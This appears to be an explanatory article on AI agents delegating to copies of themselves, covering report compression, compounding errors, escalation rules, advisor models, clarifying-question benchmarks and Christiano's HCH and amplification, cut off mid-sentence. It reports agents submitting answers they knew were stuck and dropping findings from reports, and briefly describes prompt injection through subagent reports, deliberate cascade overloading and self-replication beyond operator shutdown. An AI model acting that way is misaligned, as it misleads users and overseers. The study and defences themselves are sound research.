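# AI systems that delegate to copies of themselves: how the copies report back and how delegation fails

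## What a delegated copy is and what it reports

An AI system can split a large task into parts and give them to copies of itself or to cheaper models. The copies work separately and send their results to the one that started them, which combines them into an answer. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), developers do this to solve harder problems, finish sooner and use memory more efficiently. However, the copy that answers the user then relies on short reports about material it has never read. Delegation fails when those reports omit or distort something important, or when a copy carries on although it should have stopped or asked for help.

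A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer fixes in training. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once. Each conversation is an instance, a running session of the model with its own record of what has gone before. Two instances of one model have the same weights, but neither can access the other's conversation unless something passes text between them. A "copy" in this sense is another instance, not a duplicated file.

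Models process text in tokens, which *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025) puts at roughly 0.75 of an English word each. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and everything an instance works with has to fit inside it, including its instructions and the files it opens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) has a window of about 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 words. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This happens partly because these models relate every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens.

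On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are operations it can request, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command. The model writes the request in a fixed format. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the instance's context, and the model continues from there. Engineers call a model that works this way an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". One such tool starts another instance. The model writes a task, and the harness opens a new session with that task as the first message. When the session ends, the harness returns the session's final text to the instance that delegated the task.

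### One task, down and back

The parent is the instance that hands out a task. Developers also call it the "orchestrator", "lead agent" or "planner". The instance it starts is a child, which product documentation usually calls a "subagent" or "worker". Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". The root is the topmost instance, which answers to the user. The root and all its descendants form a delegation tree, whose depth is the number of levels below the root. A child's report is what it sends back to its parent.

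Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated session in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and gives token counts for each step. The user asks the root to have a subagent research how a program handles session timeouts, and then to fix the handling. The root writes a 120-token task, essentially one sentence asking for that research. The child's window opens with about 3,700 tokens of standing material (its own instructions, the project's conventions, and descriptions of its tools), followed by the task. The child reads 6,100 tokens of program files and returns a 420-token report. The root reads the report but not those files, then writes the fix.

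A copy can also delegate to copies of its own. In OpenAI's documentation for its multi-agent interface, each instance has a path, like a folder on a disk. In the example given, the root has two children, /root/researcher and /root/reviewer, and the reviewer has its own child, /root/reviewer/tester. If a user wants a verdict on a change to a program, the researcher might look up how other code uses the changed part, while the reviewer reads the change and the tester runs it. The tester's final answer goes to the reviewer, and the reviewer's goes to the root. If the tester finds a crash but the reviewer judges it minor and leaves it out, the root gets no sign of the crash.

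Delegation divides a problem among instances, so no instance has seen all of the material. Some systems run many instances without delegating. Epoch AI cites Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, in which several instances each attempt the whole problem.

### Three kinds of child

The most common kind of delegated copy, or child, runs the same model as its parent and starts with an empty context. It doesn't receive the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for children in Claude Code, therefore advises repeating in the task any rule the child must follow, such as ignoring a certain directory. The two built-in children that search code and gather material for plans also start without the project's written conventions, to keep them fast and cheap.

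A fork starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, has the same model, instructions and tools, and returns only its final result to the parent. Forking suits a task that would take too long to explain. It also takes less processing than briefing a fresh child with the same material, because the fork can reuse processing already done for the parent. But a fork also inherits the parent's misunderstandings. A fresh child might avoid them, or might make different mistakes because it lacks background. OpenAI lets the parent set how much of its conversation each child receives.

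The remaining kind of child runs a smaller or cheaper model than its parent. Anthropic built its 2025 research system with Claude Opus 4 as root and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as children. In Claude Code, such a child also starts with an empty context, and its context window may be smaller than its parent's. Its own children use the same model it does unless someone specifies otherwise, so if a root on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, Anthropic's low-cost model, the reviewer's children also run on Haiku. In OpenAI's interface, all instances in a tree share one model, and the built-in instructions describe them to each other as "equally intelligent and capable".

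### Delegation and self-replication

A delegating parent sends a text request for a child, which the harness accepts or refuses. The parent never touches its own weights, so the child is not an AI system that has escaped or reproduced in the sense that worries safety researchers. In self-replication, an AI system copies its own weights and program to another machine and runs them there. By default, Claude Code allows children down to three levels below the root and refuses to start another while twenty are running. The child works under permission rules that the user or their organisation has set. OpenAI sets no limit on depth or on the total number of children, but by default only three can be active at a time.

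Delegation differs in practice from self-replication in who can shut the copies down. Every child in a delegation tree runs on a service that its operator can shut down. A system that had replicated itself would run on a machine outside that operator's control, so closing the original session would not stop it. Researchers test models separately for the ability to self-replicate. Delegated work can also outlast the child that started it. In Claude Code, a command started by a child can keep running after the child's turn ends, so a "finished" child may still have work in progress.

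### Four questions to ask of any delegation

The most useful differences between systems that delegate are in what the delegated copy is told, what it sends back, what makes it ask for help, and who can stop it. Claude Code covers these points fairly completely.

Most of what a fresh child is told comes from the task its parent writes. Anthropic found that each child needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Without these, children duplicated one another's work or left gaps. The task message may be only about a hundred tokens long, and the parent has to guess which parts of its own context the child will need.

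The child sends back its final text and little else. If it reaches its turn limit, the harness marks the report as partial, which helps because half-finished work can read like finished work. A report can also carry an injected instruction, a command hidden in a web page or file that the child read, which the parent might then obey as if the user had given it. Claude Code therefore scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages and delivers the report under a header stating that instructions inside carry no authority from the user. According to Anthropic, the scan removes nothing and does not judge whether the content is malicious.

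A child escalates when it passes an input or a decision upward because it cannot handle it. In Claude Code, escalation is most dependable when a child requests an action that needs permission, because the harness automatically shows the request to the user, who can refuse that one action and let the child continue. Doubt is not escalated automatically. The harness withholds the tool for asking the user questions from every child except a fork, so any other child with an ambiguous task must either mention the ambiguity in its report (or in a message to another instance, if it has the messaging tool) or pick an interpretation and continue. Whether it mentions the ambiguity depends on the model noticing it.

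Both the user and the parent can stop a child. If the parent stopped it, a later message from the parent starts it again. If the user stopped it, the harness rejects the parent's message and returns a notice that the child was cancelled, and only the user can restart it. OpenAI's interface lets one instance interrupt another's current turn, but the interrupted instance keeps its context and can receive more work.

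### What the parent never reads

The gain from delegation and its main danger come out of the same arithmetic. Suppose a root starts twenty children, and each reads 50,000 tokens and returns a report of 500. The children read

20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 tokens,

and the root reads

20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens.

The root reads 10,000 tokens, one for every hundred that its children read. These fill a twentieth of its 200,000-token window, whereas the full million would be five times the window's size. Dividing the text among the children also cuts the number of token pairs to relate by a factor of twenty, from 10¹² in one window of a million tokens to 5 × 10¹⁰ across twenty windows of 50,000.

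A ratio of a hundred to one is on the high side. Anthropic describes children that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000, which for 50,000 tokens of reading would be between twenty-five and fifty to one. In the simulated session about timeouts, the ratio was about fifteen to one. At any of these ratios, most of what a child leaves out deserves to be left out, but the root cannot see it and so cannot tell whether the child chose well. Suppose a child reads a set of contracts and reports that all of them allow cancellation at thirty days' notice. The report would look the same whether the child checked every contract, skimmed the last few, or dropped an exception because nothing in its task suggested that exceptions mattered.

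The root can look for missing information by opening the source material itself or by asking the child a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are possible in Claude Code because a child that resumes work still has its full history, although the built-in search child runs once and cannot be resumed. But a smooth report gives the root no reason to suspect that something is missing, and without one it has no reason to make either check.

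Each added layer of delegation multiplies the compression. If each child's 50,000 tokens are a hundred reports of 500 tokens, each from a grandchild that has read 50,000 tokens, the grandchildren have read 100 million tokens in total. The root still reads 10,000, or one in ten thousand. An omission by a grandchild is now two summaries away from the instance that answers the user.

### Twenty reports that must all be right

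Omission aside, reports can be wrong, and small error rates add up faster than one might expect. Suppose the final answer is right only if all twenty reports are right, as when twenty children write parts of a program that must work together. If each report is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If a task depends on twenty copies all reporting correctly, and each copy errs once in fifty reports, the task fails about one time in three. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each copy could err only about once in two thousand reports. Some tasks tolerate more errors. In a broad search of the literature, one bad report in twenty may do very little harm.

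Now add a check that finds and repairs 80% of the wrong reports and spoils none of the right ones. The error rate per report falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that all twenty are right becomes

0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Even an imperfect check cuts failures from about 33% to 8%, but it may take a lot of computation. A checker that reads only the report can catch a contradiction or an absurd number. To find an omission, it has to read the source material, and doing that for all twenty reports means reading the million tokens again.

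Both figures, 67% and 92%, assume that errors are independent, meaning that one child's mistake makes another's no more likely. Copies of one model may well violate this assumption, because they have the same weights, often much the same instructions, and sometimes the same ambiguous sentence in their tasks. How far they share errors in practice has to be measured, but shared errors can help as well as hurt. If all twenty children are always right together or wrong together, the whole is right 98% of the time, far more often than 67%. In the other 2% of cases, however, every report is wrong and their agreement looks like confirmation.

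Shared errors do more harm to the check. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it is likely to overlook the same mistakes the children tend to make. Suppose it therefore repairs 20% of the wrong reports instead of 80%, and the children's errors are still independent of one another. The chance that all twenty reports are right is then 0.984²⁰, or about 72%, barely above the 67% with no check.

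## Schmidhuber's history compressor and model cascades: passing hard cases upward

A parent could rely on short reports if its children left out only what it could work out for itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, designed neural networks that pass information upward this way. He introduced them in a technical report, which akmaier's *Five Months in Munich* dates to 30 April 1991, and published the journal version, *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, in 1992. The networks were tiny and read streams of symbols, but they are a useful standard for later systems because their reports provably lose no information.

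### What the lower network sends up

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps an internal state that retains some information about what it has read. Schmidhuber trains one such network to predict its next input from the earlier ones. It passes a symbol and its time step to a second network only when it predicted that symbol incorrectly. The second network learns to predict its own next input, which is the next symbol the first network will fail to predict. It updates only when it receives an input, so it works on a slower time scale.

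Suppose the lower network has learned that b follows a, c follows b, a follows c, and a also follows d. It reads ten symbols:

a b c a b d a b c a

The lower network has no earlier symbol from which to predict the first one, so it sends (1, a) to the upper network. The next four symbols match its predictions. At step 6 it predicts c but receives d, so it sends (6, d). The last four symbols match again, so the upper network has received two items instead of ten.

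Those two items, the four rules and the length are enough to rebuild the sequence. One starts with a, applies the rules through step 5, puts d at step 6 and then applies the rules again. The times are essential because without them the upper network would receive only a and d, which fit the sequence a d a b c a b c a b equally well.

Schmidhuber's *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* gives the general argument that two different sequences never produce the same report. The report contains every input the predictor got wrong, and running the predictor again regenerates the rest. The argument assumes a deterministic predictor with fixed rules, since anyone rebuilding the sequence must run the same predictor that compressed it. In the multi-level version, Schmidhuber freezes a network once its predictions stop improving, and only then adds another above it.

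The history compressor was meant to learn connections between events far apart in a sequence. Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through earlier time steps to the weights responsible, and this error signal tends to fade on the way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* that, with the units then in common use, each step back along a connection multiplies the signal by at most a quarter of the connection's weight. If the weights are 2, no more than half survives each step, and after twenty steps less than a millionth is left. But if the twenty symbols between two related events are predictable, the upper network never sees them, and the two events are next to each other in its input.

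### Moving the knowledge down

In the two-network version, Schmidhuber calls the lower network the automatizer and the upper one the chunker. He trains the automatizer to produce any outputs a teacher specifies, to predict its next input, and to predict the chunker's internal state. This last task transfers knowledge from the chunker to the automatizer. Because the chunker receives the unpredicted inputs one right after another, it can quickly learn that a symbol at the start of a sequence determines something at the end, and its state comes to carry a trace of that symbol. To predict this state, the automatizer has to carry the trace too. It can then predict the end of the sequence by itself and no longer passes that input up. Ideally, the chunker ends up with nothing to do. akmaier describes this process as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another has learned.

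Schmidhuber had no proof that the two-network version is stable. Training the automatizer to imitate the chunker could make it lose predictions it had already learned.

His student Josef (Sepp) Hochreiter tested it on a task with 22 symbols. *Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer* (Schmidhuber, 1991) reports the test in detail. The networks read an unbroken stream made of two sequences in random order. One was the symbol a followed by b1 to b20, and the other was x followed by the same twenty symbols. Besides predicting each symbol, a network had to switch one output on at the end of a sequence that began with a, and off if it began with x.

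An ordinary recurrent network that traced errors back 21 steps had not solved the task, with its twenty-step gap, after a million training sequences. Even with a five-step gap, it needed between 250,000 and 3.5 million sequences in four runs. The two-network system traced errors back only three steps and solved the twenty-step task in under 5,000 sequences in 13 of 17 runs. The other four runs needed up to 35,000. In the trained automatizer, a hidden unit typically switched on at the input *a* and kept itself on for the next 21 steps, so the memory had moved into the lower network.

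Hochreiter lacked the computer time to try every setting of the ordinary network, so the network's failure after a million sequences is weaker evidence than it might seem. The task also suits the method very well, because only one symbol in 21 is unpredictable. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that such systems get worse as noise increases. On pure noise, the lower network predicts almost nothing and sends up almost everything, whether or not it matters to the task.

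### When a child should pass a case up

A cascade makes a similar saving on whole questions. A cheap model answers first, and a stronger one handles the questions passed up to it. An early version for language models was FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes FrugalGPT as trying models in increasing order of cost and stopping when a scorer judges an answer adequate.

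Call the cheap model the child and the stronger one the parent. Let q be the chance that the child is right about a case and Q the chance that the parent would be. An error costs L, and a call to the parent costs c. The child's own work is already paid for, so it drops out of the comparison. Keeping the case has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and passing it up costs (1 − Q)L + c. The child should escalate when

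(1 − q)L > (1 − Q)L + c, which simplifies to (Q − q)L > c.

Suppose the parent is right with probability Q = 0.95, a wrong answer costs L = $10, and escalating a case costs c = $0.20. Escalating is worthwhile only if the parent's probability of being right exceeds the child's by more than c/L = 0.02, so the child should escalate whenever its own probability of being right, q, is below 0.93.

The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's reject rule, from his 1957 and 1970 work on character recognition, makes a classifier refuse to decide when its best guess is too unlikely to be right. It matches the rule above if the parent never errs (Q = 1), in which case the child escalates when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's *Learning with Rejection* (2016) trains the classifier together with the rule for when it refuses, and later work on "learning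 to defer" also accounts for mistakes by whoever takes the case.

But the child has only an estimate of q. Suppose that on some class of cases it is right 80% of the time but estimates its chance at 97%. It keeps all of them, at an expected cost of $2.00 each. Passing a case up would cost $0.70 ($0.50 for the parent's errors and $0.20 for the call), so the child's overconfidence costs $1.30 a case. The child would keep these cases even if the call were free, because its estimate is higher than Q.

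A child's confidence is calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't settle whether to escalate, because that also depends on Q, the parent's chance of being right on the same case. If the child has a 60% chance of being right and the parent has 61%, passing the case up costs twenty cents and saves only ten on average. Such small gains will be common when the parent is another copy of the child's model and has no extra information.

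*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade of three models that look for false or unsupported statements. The most accurate model goes first and passes on the items it is least confident about. For three types of error, the cascade does best when the first model passes on 20–30% of items, but for another type, passing on any items reduces accuracy. So a model that is less accurate overall can still do better on the items the first model is unsure about, but not on those the first model would mostly have got right.

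Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. Two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over choosing a single model. For longer cascades, Bouchard derives that at the best settings, every boundary between models yields the same expected gain in accuracy per dollar of later cost. Otherwise, one could improve the cascade by moving spending to the boundary with the higher gain per dollar. Allowing more than two models helped on four of the five benchmarks when simulated confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a third or fourth model is worth adding mainly when the confidence scores are good.

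### Consulting a stronger model during the task

A cascade usually decides whether to pass a task upward after the child has finished its answer. On a fifty-step task that may be late, because one wrong assumption at step three can spoil all the later steps. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheap "executor" that does the whole task and can consult a stronger "advisor" while it works. This reverses the usual division of labour, used in Cursor's coding agents, where a strong model plans and cheaper ones do the work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. With an advisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points on programming tasks, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%. These measurements come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and the two Sonnet runs also differed in their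 thinking settings and instructions.

According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor calls the advisor with an empty input, and Anthropic's server supplies the full transcript, including the user's request and all tool results. The advisor can therefore catch a misreading that the executor would not have mentioned in a question. Its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The executor still has to decide when to call, and on coding tasks it tends to call too rarely.

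*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of consultations matters. The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. At set points, such as a stall or the moment before delivery, a small separate program called ARIA decided whether to consult the advisor. Its decision depended only on how far the task had come (four stages), whether the evidence so far was absent, clean or an error, and whether the advisor had already given advice, not on the executor's confidence. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 situations. ARIA learned from finished tasks in which of these a consultation is worthwhile, using a reward of 1 for a solved task minus a fixed penalty for each consultation, which corresponds to c in the escalation rule.

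On 50 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair faults in real programs, the results over three runs were:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Executor, with a model deciding when to consult | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Executor, consulting at random points | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Executor, with ARIA deciding when to consult | 48.0% | $22.09 |
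| Advisor alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

Random consultation used nearly as many calls per task as ARIA (2.53 against 2.78), so most of ARIA's advantage over it comes from timing. When the coordinating model chose for itself when to consult, it did so only 0.41 times per task, and 77% of the consultations whose timing could be determined came in the final third of the task. Models may have memorised some of these tasks, which would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison. On a more mixed set of terminal tasks, ARIA and a fixed schedule both scored 34.7%, although ARIA cost slightly less.

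Ordinary cascades did badly on the programming tasks. FrugalGPT solved 31.3% for $22.61. AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer before deciding whether to pass the task up, solved 52.0% for $59.68. The advisor alone solved more for less money, presumably because AutoMix's bill includes failed attempts and checks as well as the strong model's work.

Another option is to tell the child when to ask for help. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the instructions for a model that answers questions by search list fairly concrete signs of trouble, including passages that conflict, repeated searches that add nothing, and an answer that rests on memory instead of the retrieved text. These are easier to check for than a general feeling of doubt, though the model still has to notice that two passages conflict.

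### Whether models ask when they should

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured. A database question might mention "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", or two requirements might contradict each other. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated human, which supplies the missing fact if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

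Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information. When they had to ask for it, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39.3%, and the worst, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 5.3%. On programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The benchmark exaggerates how much failing to ask matters in everyday use, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solve by guessing. But the models could do the work and could ask questions, and they failed mostly because they didn't ask the right ones.

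A model has to find every gap to succeed in this test. Claude's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it finds each gap independently at that rate, it finds all four in a task only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). OpenAI's models seldom detected that anything was missing and continued from wrong assumptions. Claude often detected that something was missing, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

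Newer models still ask few clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the user had already stated. When agents asked about an omitted requirement on information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% when the original, fuller requests stated it. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four personas named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024.

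Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, by giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. They tested it on only 30 unseen tasks in each field, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

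### Why a language model can miss its own error

Schmidhuber's lower network never has to judge its own reliability, because it escalates only when the next symbol differs from its prediction. A language model that has misread its task has no next symbol to reveal the error. It can write a fluent answer to the wrong question, and it may not escalate because its estimate of q comes from the same misreading.

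Some tasks give a model something close to the compressor's signal, as when a program crashes. But Sowietzki and colleagues found that mistakes in customer-service conversations seldom produced an explicit error. ARIA still raised success in those conversations from 72.5% to 93.3%, because it had learned, from the final outcomes of earlier tasks, when advice tends to help. So a separate program can time consultations well even when nothing in the current case looks wrong, if it has enough earlier cases with known outcomes to learn from.

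The compressor's second advantage is that its upper network changes the weights of the lower one, so the lower network stops passing up a type of case after passing it up often enough. An advisor's guidance enters only one conversation and doesn't change the executor's weights, so the next session is likely to need the same advice unless a developer trains on the exchange or saves the lesson where later sessions will read it.

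### Confident misreadings, deceptive cases and too many escalations

One common remedy is to run the child several times and escalate when its answers differ. This works well against random slips. If each run errs independently 20% of the time, all five runs are wrong only once in about 3,000 cases. But the method misses misreadings that the runs share. If an ambiguous sentence in the task misleads the model nine times in ten, it misleads all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the harness doesn't escalate because their answers agree.

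A check that is independent of the child can do better. If the child misreads the task and then writes its own tests, its program may pass them all and still be wrong. Anthropic suggests telling the executor that a passing self-test is no evidence against the advisor's advice. But no test or stronger model can supply a fact that only the user has, so filling the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks requires asking the user.

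An executor that consults its advisor at fixed points doesn't have to rely on doubt to decide when to ask. Anthropic offers an instruction that the executor must call the advisor before its first change to a file, and describes this as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A close variant raised Haiku 4.5's success on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered it by about 4 points on a web-browsing test. ARIA learned something similar for programming, where more than half of its consultations came just before delivery. But in 58% of ARIA's failures on programming tasks, the main fault was that the executor received relevant advice and did not act on it.

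Any rule that decides too early whether a case is hard will misjudge those that only look easy. RouteLLM, which chooses between the weak and the strong model before work begins, solved 30.0% of the programming tasks for $25.03, while ARIA solved 48.0% at a lower cost. Trinh and colleagues found the same weakness when a model asks questions too early. When Claude could read a database task but not inspect the database, its questions covered 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A child should therefore inspect what it has to work with before deciding whether it can do the job.

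Better calibration is of limited help with deceptive cases. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses cases with known answers to build, for each new input, a set of plausible answers. It accepts an answer only if the set contains no others, and otherwise escalates. This guarantees a limit on the system's error rate, but only on average over cases like the known ones. Suppose that 5% of cases are deceptive, and that a child is right on 99% of ordinary cases and 20% of deceptive ones. Overall, it is right 95% of the time. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, 0.95 is a perfectly calibrated estimate for every case, and under the earlier costs it answers them all itself. But if the parent is right on 95% of the deceptive cases, each one the child keeps instead of escalating loses $7.30 on average.

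Sending the parent a random one in twenty of the child's confident answers would show roughly how often those answers are wrong, and on what kinds of cases. At $0.20 a call, this audit costs one cent per confident answer. It will still miss any mistake that the parent also makes.

All of these remedies can send up more than the parent can handle. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, which is slower for the user than doing the work by hand. A stronger model can be consulted more often than a user, and the extra consultations can be worth the money. When Sowietzki and colleagues let the executor consult at every opportunity, raising the limit from four calls to ten increased success on the programming tasks from 34.0% to 54.7%, above ARIA's 48.0%, for about $28. In the customer-service conversations, the same change made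 results worse and increased the cost. An attacker can also overload the parent deliberately. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes inputs that lower a cheap model's confidence so that the cascade calls the expensive model more often than its operator planned.

The escalation rule accounts for a busy parent if c includes the delay to other cases as well as the price of the call. If a queue raises c from $0.20 to $1.00, the child should escalate only when its confidence is below 0.85 instead of 0.93, so the least valuable requests drop out first. A fixed cap is cruder because it can run out before the hardest decision. In Anthropic's advisor tool, an executor that has used up its allowance for a turn gets an error message instead of advice and continues without it.

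## Christiano's recursive consultation: answering a question with copies of the answerer

A cascade needs a stronger answerer for the hard cases. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2018, considered what a person could do with no one stronger to ask but any number of copies of themselves to consult. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) describes a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offers it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after much fuller reflection.

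Nobody can build HCH, but it is a useful test case for delegation. Each copy is as honest and careful as the person at the root, so if the tree gives a bad answer, the cause is probably how the copies divided the work.

### One question through two levels

Suppose Hugh has to advise a city on whether to build a tram line or a bus network. He asks two copies of himself, A and B, and each of them asks two more.

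| Copy | Question it sees | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | What would each design cost to build? | Tram $900 million, buses $300 million |
| A2 | What would each cost to run per year? | Tram $20 million, buses $25 million |
| A | What would each cost over thirty years? | Tram $1.5 billion, buses $1.05 billion |
| B1 | How many people would live near a stop? | Tram 200,000, buses 180,000 |
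| B2 | What share of them would ride each day? | Tram 30%, buses 25% |
| B | How many people would ride each day? | Tram 60,000, buses 45,000 |

A sees only its own question and the answers from A1 and A2. Hugh, at the root, sees only the original question and the answers from A and B. He divides cost by ridership and gets $25,000 per daily passenger for the tram and about $23,300 for the buses, so he recommends the buses. Choosing cost per passenger as the measure is a value judgement that only the root makes.

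Every copy answered its question correctly, but the recommendation may still be wrong. Suppose the buses wear out after fifteen years and a new fleet costs $150 million. A1 leaves this out because it isn't part of building the network, and A2 leaves it out because it isn't a yearly running cost. With the new fleet included, the buses cost about $26,700 per passenger, more than the tram. A could have asked a third copy whether anything would need replacing, but neither answer it received gave it a reason to ask.

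A reader called cousin_it, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that many different machines probably satisfy the definition of HCH, some of them strange. If Hugh responds to a certain question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer, then a machine that answers "yes" and a machine that answers "no" both fit the definition. Limiting the depth of delegation removes the ambiguity, since the copies at the bottom have to answer alone. The tree is still far too big to run. If each copy consults ten others, six levels of delegation put a million copies at the bottom.

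### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, replace most of the tree with a trained model. Their method, iterated amplification, works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A model M answers it. The person repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes a final answer.
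2. The researchers train M to give that final answer directly from the original question.
3. The person now has a better M to consult, answers harder questions with it, and M learns from those answers in turn.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person with access to a model M, and defines the imitative version of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random, so Amp(M) can answer only the questions the person can handle alone. Once M has learned to answer those, the person can use them as subquestions for slightly harder questions, which M then learns to answer in turn. If all goes well, M ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the person, although each training example needs only one level of delegation.

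People are slow, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. This predictor then divides most of the questions. The researchers record the person's decisions, train the predictor, generate answers and train M all at the same time.

The method has no outside measure of a good answer. M learns what counts as good only from how the person combines subanswers, for example from Hugh's decision to compare costs per passenger. Christiano and colleagues intend the method for tasks where no such measure exists. For a model trained on the long-term effects of transit designs, for instance, each new data point would take about ten years to arrive.

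### The 2018 experiments

They tested the method on five small computing tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. One task concerns a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to an item, no two to the same one. M has to find where an item ends up after, say, thirteen steps. The algorithm queries M for the item's position after six steps, queries it again for the position six steps after that, and looks up the last step itself. At first, M can learn to answer only for two and three steps, which the algorithm can work out from single lookups. The algorithm can then use M's answers to work out four to seven steps, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

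Without training, dividing the question this way saves no lookups. A question about 63 steps still ends up needing 63 lookups, the same as walking through the permutation one step at a time. The gain comes from training M to answer in one go, which it may well do by a different method from the algorithm's.

The tasks grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever M matched at least 85% of its training answers. The table gives the number of times the researchers had to call the dividing algorithm.

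| Task | What the model has to find | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item is after up to 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through earlier ones | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group an item belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

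Ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the tasks with somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but the only correct answers to whole questions used in its training were those the tree had produced. So learning how to divide a problem can take far less expert effort than learning from solved problems.

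The experiments support the training loop and very little else. Christiano and colleagues point out that they used a hand-written algorithm to divide the questions, so the results do not show whether people can divide interesting real questions. They also picked tasks in which the training questions already covered all the subquestions that would come up. With real questions, the designer would have to ensure this coverage.

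### Hiding the attack from every copy

Christiano also has a security argument for dividing questions finely. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person or model stop cooperating, for instance by persuading them to sabotage the work. Adding more copies doesn't help if they all read the same messages, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the rest. "Security amplification" means arranging copies so that the group is harder to attack than any one of them.

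Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single copy, and k⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to divide further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a group of copies can divide any dangerous input until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than kᴬ. Christiano hopes to build groups out of such groups, increasing the required complexity each time until no feasible attack is left.

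Christiano proposes dividing inputs with a procedure called meta-execution. A message consists of text and pointers to other messages, so a copy can handle a book without reading it. A copy can follow a pointer, start another copy, send a copy a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to its parent. Following a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a parent must give part of its budget to any child it consults, which limits the size of the whole tree of copies. A copy that runs out must reply at once, but it can use that reply to ask for more.

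To measure complexity, Christiano imagines asking a cooperative person for a question at random. If μ(Q) is the chance of getting question Q, then

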